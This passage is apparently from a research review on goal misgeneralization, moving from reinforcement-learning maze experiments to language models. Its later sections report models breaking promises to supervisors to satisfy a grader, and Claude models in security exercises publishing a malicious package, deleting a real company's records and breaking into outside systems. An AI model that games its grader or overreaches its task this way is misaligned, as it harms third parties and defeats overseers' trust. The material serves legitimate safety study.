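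4. Its average loss is at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α. If α ≤ ε, the policy is within the tolerance.

Suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, and the best policy scores 1 in every level. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there scores 1 in 99% of training levels and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. Training may stop at any average of 0.98 or more, so it may stop with this policy. If every level after training has the cheese outside the corner, the mouse's average falls to 0. In general, if a share β of the later levels is distinguishing, the policy loses more than βC on average.

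The discount factor in the experiments was 0.999, so a delay of ten steps reduces the reward by about 1%. When α is 0.01, ignoring the cheese whenever it is out of the corner therefore lowers the average return about as much as taking ten unnecessary steps in every level, so average return alone can't be used to distinguish a mouse with the wrong goal from one that is slightly slow.

The theorem shows only that training may accept such a policy. It doesn't establish how likely that is, because it leaves out the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some policies more readily than others. Nobody knows ε in advance, so we also can't use the theorem to predict the value of α at which a given network will start to go wrong. When α is 0, the proxy-pursuing policy is acceptable even with a tolerance of zero. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers this case.

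### Minimizing the worst regret

Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy earns there. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and about 1 when it is elsewhere. If α is 0.01, its average regret is only 0.01, but its worst regret is still about 1.

This suggests a different training objective, minimax expected regret. In this setup, an adversary sees the policy and picks the mix of levels where the policy's average regret is highest. The goal of training is to find the policy with the lowest regret against this adversary. By Theorem 2, if training gets within ε of this minimum, the policy's return is within ε of the best return on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

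The proof relies on the mouse being able to see the whole maze, which means some policy is best in every level and has no regret anywhere. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε against the adversary. The adversary could have picked any of the levels that the mouse meets later, so the mouse's average regret there is also at most ε. With ε at 0.02, the corner-seeking mouse fails the test by a wide margin. The share α does not appear in the result because the adversary can pick rare levels at any frequency.

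Conversely, any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

If an imperfect adversary finds levels whose regret is within δ of the worst, the guarantee only weakens from ε to ε + δ. But if it never finds a distinguishing level, δ can be almost the whole range of returns, which makes the guarantee useless.

An adversary that selected for low returns instead of high regret would do much worse, because it would choose mazes where the cheese is unreachable. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most runs about 80% of the selected levels had unreachable cheese, and the mice did badly even with the cheese in the corner. Regret avoids this problem because a level where the best possible return is 0 has a regret of 0.

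### How training can look for high regret

For ordinary training, the researchers used domain randomization. Each cycle, it draws a new batch of levels from the fixed mix and trains on all of them. They compared it with two existing methods designed to select levels with high regret. In both, the "adversary" is a stored collection of up to 4096 levels and a program that chooses which ones to keep.

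In some cycles, robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws new levels from the ordinary mix, lets the mouse try them without learning from them, and estimates the mouse's regret on each. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates. In other cycles, the mouse trains on levels PLR has kept, and PLR updates their estimates. PLR can show the mouse a rare level many times, but only after that level has turned up by chance.

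ACCEL does the same and also edits the stored levels. After each round of training on stored levels, it makes twelve small random changes to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. In the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so corner levels stayed corner levels, but editing a single level with its cheese elsewhere could produce many more levels of that kind.

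Both methods need an estimate of regret. The mouse's current return is easy to measure by letting it play, but the best possible return is usually unknown. The researchers tried two ways to supply it:

- The max-latest estimator uses the highest return that the mouse has ever earned in that level. It works in any environment, but it is too low if the mouse has never done well there.
- The oracle-latest estimator calculates the exact best return. In the cheese maze, a program finds the shortest path to the cheese and discounts the reward for its length. This is possible only because the researchers know how to solve the maze, and it stands in for better estimators that do not exist yet.

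### Where training went wrong

The researchers ran these methods in three environments. The first was cheese in the corner. The second was a maze with cheese and a dish, usually in the same cell, where the proxy goal is to reach the dish and reaching either one ends the episode. The third was a rebuilt version of the game of keys and chests in which an earlier agent had hoarded useless keys. Its ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and its distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The distinction between ordinary and distinguishing levels is less exact here than in the cheese mazes, because how far the agent must detour to collect extra keys depends on where they lie.

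| Environment | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training recovers | Regret-based selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeds at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Succeeds at lower shares than ordinary training |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Depends heavily on the regret estimate |

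Below these shares, the mice still did well on ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they got less cheese but more often reached the corner or the dish, so they had kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal.

The failures of ordinary training did not come from a lack of examples. A run of 200 million steps, with 256 new levels for every 32,768 steps, uses about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, the mouse trained on about 16,000 such levels and still learned to go to the corner.

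The selection methods generally trained on distinguishing levels more often than those levels appeared in the underlying mix, and this was usually enough to correct the goal. ACCEL with the exact regret calculation did best, succeeding in all three environments at every nonzero share the researchers tested. At one level in 100,000, a run in the cheese mazes would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels, but ACCEL could detect their high regret and fill its collection with edited copies. PLR with the max-latest estimator was the least robust selection method overall.

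For each setting in the corner maze, the researchers took one trained mouse and moved the cheese through all 122 available cells of a single maze. Mice trained with the better methods fetched the cheese from more positions, but even some successful mice failed when it was in certain cells.

### What moves the threshold

If Theorem 1 describes what happens in practice, longer training should help by bringing the policy closer to the best one and so reducing ε. In the dish maze it helped a little. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seeking mice after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, ordinary training did not get as far in 1.5 billion steps as most of the selection methods did in 200 million.

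The input format made a larger difference. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, one for each kind of object. In the main experiments, one grid showed the cheese and six identical grids showed the dish, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers used a single grid for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares. Extra copies of the dish grid made ordinary training much more likely to fail, while the selection methods did about as well as before. The 1% threshold in the dish maze is therefore specific to this input format, and a designer can't assume it applies to another task.

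Brown and Young found a related effect in agents that learned to reach one colored shape and then another. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value the second goal's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. Something similar could happen in the cheese maze, because once the corner predicts nearly all the reward, the network gains little by learning about the cheese. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts which objects an agent will prefer from its training history. Such a model could supply part of what Theorem 1 leaves out, although theirs covers only their own mazes and doesn't account for the share of distinguishing levels.

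Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) propose a more general theory in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. It predicts that reinforcement learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and they saw this happen in sudden steps in a small grid world. If "go to the corner" is the simpler policy, a mouse might learn it first and abandon it only when distinguishing levels make the remaining regret large enough. That would fit the thresholds, but the theory alone doesn't predict where they should fall.

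### When the regret estimate misleads

In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the mouse's own best attempts. This estimate fails most clearly when the mouse has never earned anything in a level. If the best possible return there is 1, the mouse's true regret is 1, but its highest and latest returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0. The program then discards the level, even though it is the one the mouse most needs.

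This matters less in the cheese mazes, because a mouse that wanders a little will sometimes find the cheese, and one success is enough to raise the estimate. Doing well in a distinguishing level of keys and chests takes a longer run of lucky moves, because the mouse has to pick up a key and then find one of only three chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility then became a disadvantage. Misleading estimates could distort its training more than PLR's, because ACCEL could also create new levels that scored well on them.

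*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this estimate is a weak point. In their mazes, a few levels have a locked door across the only path to the goal, so the agent must first find a key. They point out that a standard estimator much like max-latest needs at least one good run to recognize such a level, and that a good run is least likely in the hardest levels. They also found that methods like PLR, which rely on drawing useful levels at random, fail as mazes get larger. Their own program builds each level piece by piece while the agent explores it, so it gets more frequent feedback on which pieces cause trouble.

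Their new estimator uses the agent's own predictions of reward. If the predicted return is high at one point and much lower a few steps later, the agent has probably made a mistake in between, and the size of the drop gives an estimate of regret. The estimator improved every selection method they tried.

It might also help with proxy goals. A mouse that expects a reward in the corner and finds nothing there would show this kind of drop, even if it had never reached the cheese. However, the predictions can also be too high in unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. That rule would throw out a distinguishing level in which the mouse always goes to the corner.

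Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best possible return. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about keeping a system out of unsafe states, explains that early in training this second network also fails in cases that are hard but possible. Both networks then earn the same low return, so the estimated regret is again 0. Training a fresh network to its best performance in each case would solve this, but it would take a great deal of computation.

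Another option is to choose levels by learnability instead of regret. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers this approach and reports an argument that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare, as in driving, where rewards mostly come from reaching a destination or crashing. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a level, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. A mouse that ignores the cheese but bumps into it in half its attempts would train on that level often. If it never found the cheese, p and the level's learnability would both be 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that, when they wrote, nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

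### Levels that training can reach

Theorem 2 covers only levels that the adversary can choose. When α was 0 and the edits never moved the cheese, no method had any distinguishing levels to select, and all of them failed.

The researchers then tried edits that could change the kind of level. In one version of ACCEL, the last of the twelve edits moved the cheese to a random place. This version found plenty of distinguishing levels and learned the intended goal even with α at 0. But someone had to choose to let the program move the cheese, and a designer who already suspects that the cheese's position matters could simply randomize it from the start. The method is more useful when a simulator can vary hundreds of features and the designer doesn't know which ones matter, because the program can search for the changes that cause regret.

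The levels that distinguish the two goals don't need to cover every case. In another experiment, the training levels had cheese only within a small square around the corner, while the test levels had it anywhere. Training on levels selected for regret was sometimes enough to teach the mouse to look for cheese throughout the maze. Ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the square.

If a designer can't produce any distinguishing level before the agent goes into use, Abdel Sadek and colleagues say other methods may be necessary, such as an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Getting an agent to ask in time is not easy either. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent mostly asked for help after it had missed the coin.

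Theorem 2 also relies on the mouse seeing the whole maze. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. Whatever it does, an adversary can make it lose half the reward on average. The smallest possible worst-case regret is then 0.5, and a mouse that needlessly loses up to half the reward in ordinary mazes still meets the standard. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can stall learning. Once the agent's regret is no higher than the unavoidable amount on any level, the adversary picks only levels where the agent can't improve. The paper proposes a refined objective, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect a refinement of this kind to restore the guarantee.

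### Rewards that are right in rare cases

Selecting for regret gives rare levels more influence on training, so it becomes more important that the reward is correct in those levels. In the mazes the reward is always correct, because the program rewards the agent for getting the cheese wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases, which their designers are least likely to have considered. If so, training the agent more often on those cases would teach it to follow the mistaken reward.

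The same idea might extend to uncertainty about the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies rewards that only partly match what the designer wants. As future work, it proposes training for the lowest worst-case regret over a range of assumptions about how close the match is, and it cites the maze results as a reason to expect this to be robust.

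Regret also leaves out how bad a failure is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that measures based on the best possible performance can't separate a disappointing outcome from a harmful one, and proposes comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. In the go-or-stop machine, suppose that going earns 100 when the way is clear, a collision earns -100 and stopping earns 0. Stopping when the way is clear and hitting an obstacle then both have a regret of 100, but only the collision leaves things worse than if there had been no machine.

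## Language models: widely reinforced strategies and failures too rare for tests to show

In the cheese mazes, levels with the cheese away from the corner could correct the proxy goal because the reward in those levels was right. Language models can acquire a proxy goal that this remedy may not correct. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further by reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, with an automated grader scoring each attempt. A model that does what its users and developers want scores well when the grader is accurate, but a model that does whatever the grader rewards scores well even when the grader is wrong. Training tasks on which the two goals lead to different behavior therefore reward the wrong goal.

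Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without acting on such beliefs, as the CoinRun agent did by running to the right.

### Why varied training favors general strategies

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to measure what makes some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures on a trait so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments, where an environment is one kind of training task together with its grader.

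An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis, and its steps are easy to follow. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates them roughly like this:

1. In each kind of task, the model may act on any of several motivations. Each leads to some behavior, which earns a certain reward on average.
2. When a behavior earns a high reward, the model gets better at it and becomes more likely to act on the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations.
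3. Both changes carry over to other tasks, and they carry over more strongly to similar ones.

Every environment has a grader, so a habit of working out what the grader rewards can raise scores in all of them, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle is of little use elsewhere.

A simple calculation, which is not from either work, shows why the variety of environments matters. Suppose a training run reinforces 10,000 successful attempts, divided equally among the environments. At the start, 1% of successes come from reasoning about the grader and 99% come from local habits, each of which works in only one environment. Both kinds of success earn the same reward.

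| Number of environments | Reinforcements for each local habit | Reinforcements for reward-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 990 | 100 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 1000 | 9.9 | 100 |

With a fixed amount of training, each added environment reduces the practice that each local habit gets, but not the practice that reward-seeking gets. If reward-seeking starts with a share p of the successes, it gains more than any local habit once there are more than (1 − p)/p environments. That threshold is 99 environments for a share of 1% and 999 for a share of 0.1%, so a strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* has a broadly similar boundary, which is close to a straight line on log-log axes. General rules spread in XCS for a related reason, since they enter more action sets than narrow rules do.

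The count leaves out two effects. Local habits can carry over between similar environments, so a hundred variations on one puzzle may act like a single environment. Strategies also get more practice as they become more common, which would increase any early advantage one has over the others.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument applies to every strategy that works widely. Careful arithmetic and trying to do what the user wants also help in many environments. Training in varied environments therefore can't by itself explain why a model would seek reward instead of following its user's intentions. Reward-seeking would need some advantage of its own, such as a higher starting share or graders that make mistakes. If a grader accepts code that passes the tests without solving the problem, a reward-seeking model can collect rewards that an honest attempt would miss.

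### Which side a trained model takes

To measure reward-seeking, researchers have to separate two goals that usually lead to the same answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study used several checkpoints of OpenAI's language model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

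The main test of honesty used two copies of each checkpoint, trained on opposite sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set swaps these preferences. Both copies then received a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A reward-seeking model should break the promise more often after training on the first set, while a model that sides with its developers should break it more often after training on the second.

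| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both checkpoints tended to favor the grader, the late one much more strongly. The difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone, because at the early checkpoint both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made promises more prominent in general. At the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the original rate, so the model already behaved much as if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing.

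The researchers could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe the description or might recognize it as a test. In one example, the newer model gpt-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. Training on documents is meant to change what the model believes, even for a claim as odd as "OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops."

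A second set of experiments used harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding tests, the average tendency to side with the grader rose over the training run, though the size of the trend varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the possibility that later checkpoints simply absorb documents more readily.

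Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. After training that taught the model to cheat on tests for reward, the shift was 86 points.

These results show that reward-seeking increased with more training of a certain kind. The experiment followed one training run and did not compare narrow training with varied training, so it doesn't show that variety caused the increase. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell from this why the results differ.

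Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. As Højmark and colleagues point out, the usual remedy for a proxy goal is to add training situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader scores well in those situations too. If developers penalize a particular kind of misbehavior, the model may learn only that graders penalize it in that setting. The model would then fail where there is no grader, where the grader is easy to fool, or where the model misjudges what the grader rewards.

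### Security exercises that reached real systems

In 2026 several language models attacked real organizations during exercises that were meant to be simulated. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had set them "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

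In July, Anthropic reported three incidents, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs where Claude could have reached the internet. It found a fourth in August. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic describes what happened:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
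- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule. It then broke into neighboring systems that belonged to outsiders, and stopped when it recognized a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

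Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now attributes the behavior to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

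Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It has analyzed the first three incidents in detail and the fourth only briefly.

### Had the models learned that every target is simulated?

Security exercises normally use simulated systems, so "treat every target as simulated" would be a plausible overgeneral rule. It would hold in nearly every exercise but fail when someone connects the exercise to the internet by mistake.

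Some of the evidence fits this reading. Mythos 5 took even the security scanners that installed its package to be scripted parts of the exercise. It could recognize real systems but rarely did so during the exercise. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labeled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions during the incident.

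Opus 4.7 doesn't fit this pattern. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company, but it attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic also restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed what they saw. If the models had attacked because they mistakenly believed they were in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have stopped the attacks.

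| Model | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the systems were real | Continued about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to stay within the exercise, just before its next action | Stopped 90% of the time |
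| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Research model | A real company's name replaced with a fictional one | Stopped in none of the runs, compared with 5.5% originally |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the environment was real | Stopped every time |
| Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorized the attack | Attacked much less often |

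Beliefs about the environment made a clear difference for the research model but much less for Mythos 5. At one decision point, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, and adding signs of a real system raised this to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without those signs.

Perhaps the models were just following the prompt. The prompt said there was no internet access and never specified which systems were off limits, so a literal reader could conclude that any system the models could reach was part of the challenge. The effects of the reminders and the clues about authorization support this explanation. So does another test, in which Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

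But the prompt doesn't explain why Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is not normally part of such an exercise. It also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs in a simulated version of the incident, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Another possibility is that training rewarded recklessness. A model that keeps trying after an obstacle will solve more exercises than one that stops to ask whether to continue, and in a sealed simulation persistence does no harm. This would explain why Mythos 5 carried on despite evidence that its target was real. It would also explain why a reminder lost much of its effect after only three turns, which a fixed rule about simulations would not predict.

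The evidence that training caused this is weaker. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its training transcripts, but the bias did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. This test covered only biased reasoning, so training could still have rewarded recklessness. Anthropic found no single root cause, though adding more training tasks aimed at alignment did reduce biased reasoning.

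The rule "treat every target as simulated" describes part of what the research model did but cannot account for all three incidents. A broader rule, "any system within reach is part of the exercise," fits better because it also covers Opus 4.7's behavior. This rule would be correct whenever engineers had isolated the exercise properly. But Mythos 5's behavior depended on how recently it had seen a reminder, so a tendency to press on with the task seems at least as important as any rule about which targets are allowed.

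### What a clean test record can rule out

Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehavior this serious. Tests miss such failures partly because testing is much smaller in scale than the use that follows.

The arithmetic for a language model that has passed every test is the same as for an XCS rule that has not yet made a mistake. If the model fails in a fraction p of its uses, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the model would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

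After 1000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing all 1000 tests, and should then fail about 100 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses would still be 63%.

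Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. That is about one in every 23,500 runs Anthropic reviewed in July. A random sample of 1,000 of the reviewed runs would have had about a 96% chance of containing none of the six.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. If a model fails only in situations that the tests leave out, running more of the same tests will not reveal the failure.

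When developers know which situation to test, a few trials can be enough. Suppose one exercise in 10,000 has a faulty internet connection, and a model does serious harm in 80% of the exercises with that fault. A thousand ordinary exercises have about a 10% chance of including at least one with the fault. But if the developers create the fault on purpose, two trials have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. If the model does harm in 30% of the faulty exercises instead, ten trials have a 97% chance. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise of this kind to its tests.

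Reward-seeking also makes a clean record less informative. A test usually has its own grader, so a reward-seeking model has a reason to behave well in it. The record then bounds the failure rate only in situations where the model expects to be graded, which may be where it is least likely to fail.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that records only whether the model failed doesn't measure how likely it was to fail. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a question that got a safe answer in the test may still get a dangerous one once in a thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

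A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular behavior, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. Researchers can estimate this by asking the same question many times. For one exact answer, they can calculate the probability directly from the model's outputs, which takes much less computation.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the more queries people send, the higher the worst one is likely to be. To forecast how fast it rises, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

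ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the score only one query in n exceeds often rises in a nearly straight line with log n when n is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

In an invented example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and a straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. A developer who asked each of 1000 test queries once would probably have seen no failures.

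Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1000 queries, they forecast the probability that the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would elicit such information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

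The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to believe that a model is safe to release.

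The method also worked for misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, which are standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the error was 14 points, compared with 18. Developers most need forecasts in these cases. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it would do in a real task.

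Each forecast depends on only ten queries, so it can change a lot with the choice of test set. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, for example from 100 to 100,000, whereas popular models receive billions. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to hold for larger increases, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source, so the method can forecast rare failures on familiar kinds of queries but has no basis for forecasting failures on new kinds. If every test exercise is properly sealed off from the internet, the ten highest scores may be of little use in predicting what a model does once it has reached the internet. The method also requires someone to define the dangerous behavior in advance.

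Developers can instead search for failures directly, without waiting for a rare query to turn up by chance. They can optimize prompts until one produces the behavior, or train the model to show it. But as Jones and colleagues note, such a search can find failures too unlikely ever to occur in practice, and it can miss real ones if it covers the wrong kind of input.

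## Where rule learners and neural agents fail alike and where they differ

The rule learners and neural networks in these cases often both handle common situations well and rare ones badly. Several mechanisms can produce that pattern, so it is weak evidence of a shared cause. No published work appears to apply classifier-system theory to goal misgeneralization, so the comparison below is new and untested. In the closest existing work, Stein and colleagues ran XCS and a DQN on the same control tasks but did not vary how often exceptions occurred.

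The classifier-system cases point to five causes.

| Cause | Where rule learners show it | Counterpart in neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit averaged over unlike situations | The two-state example; ZCS in the corridor | Demonstrated in image classifiers and small transformers, though it arises differently |
| Errors small enough to tolerate | XCS beyond its theoretical imbalance limit; distant cells of Woods14 | Fits the cheese mazes, but nobody has measured the tolerance |
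| Errors forgotten | The imbalanced multiplexer; probably the larger mazes | Networks forget too, but by other mechanisms |
| Rare situations starved of learning | The imbalanced multiplexer; the larger mazes | Partly demonstrated: replaying rare levels helps in the cheese mazes |
| Exceptions removed by compression | Subsumption in Maze5 | Demonstrated in image classifiers, but not in agents |

The original CoinRun agent fits none of these rows, because its training contained no exceptions. It resembles an XCS rule that has not yet made a mistake. Reward-seeking language models don't fit either, since a faulty grader rewards the wrong behavior in exactly the cases where training could have corrected it.

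### Averaging over unlike situations

In a strength-based system, the reward a rule earns in one state raises its score in another. A neural classifier doesn't mix up credit this way, because training compares its output with the right answer for each example. But training adds up the corrections from all examples to update the same parameters, so common examples can outweigh rare ones.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, measured this in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. Checking only whether the largest number was odd or even gave the right answer in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples. At 70% and 90%, networks with a single layer learned this shortcut and kept it for all 15,000 passes through the data. Their average accuracy was at least 90% on examples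 where the shortcut worked, but at most 20% where it failed.

Chou and Hoang also computed the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training makes to the parameters, separately for ordinary examples and exceptions. In the simplest networks trained on 90% ordinary examples, the two gradients ended up pointing in almost opposite directions, and the one for exceptions was 8.8 times as large. Because there were nine ordinary examples for each exception, their total effects nearly canceled. At 70%, the exceptions' gradient was 2.4 times as large, close to the 7:3 ratio of ordinary examples to exceptions. Similarly, the strength of "always go" settled at 900, where frequent small gains balanced rare large losses.

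Image classifiers make a similar compromise when they can't fit every training example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. With a strong penalty on large parameters, standard training reached 95.7% accuracy overall but only 21.3% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

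*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a misleading feature and its test error. Relying on the shortcut can therefore improve performance on data like the training data, so it may not be a mistake by the usual measure.

A network with more capacity can avoid this compromise. Some of Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks learned the true rule from the same data that the one-layer networks failed to learn it from. But in a strength-based classifier system without reward sharing, the overgeneral rule in the two-state example stays stronger than the correct one no matter how many rules the population can hold.

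### Two kinds of tolerance

The tolerances ε0 in XCS and ε in Theorem 1 by Abdel Sadek and colleagues both limit the share of exceptions a learner can ignore. When exceptions are rare, halving either tolerance halves that share.

But ε0 applies to a single rule and ε to the whole policy. Suppose a rule covers 1% of all situations and is wrong in a tenth of them. With rewards of 1000 and 0, its expected error is 180, far above an ε0 of 10. The same mistakes reduce a policy's average return by only 0.1%, so training that stops within 1% of the best return can leave them in place. XCS is therefore better able to detect a rule that often fails within a small region.

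A designer can also lower ε0 by changing one setting, but lowering ε, the value reached when training stops, requires longer training or a better method.

### Whether success erases an error

In XCS, a run of successes erases the record of a mistake, as in the imbalanced multiplexer. Neural networks can behave in almost the opposite way. Once a network confidently gets an ordinary example right, that example's gradient shrinks toward zero. More examples like it then barely change the parameters, while exceptions still produce large gradients.

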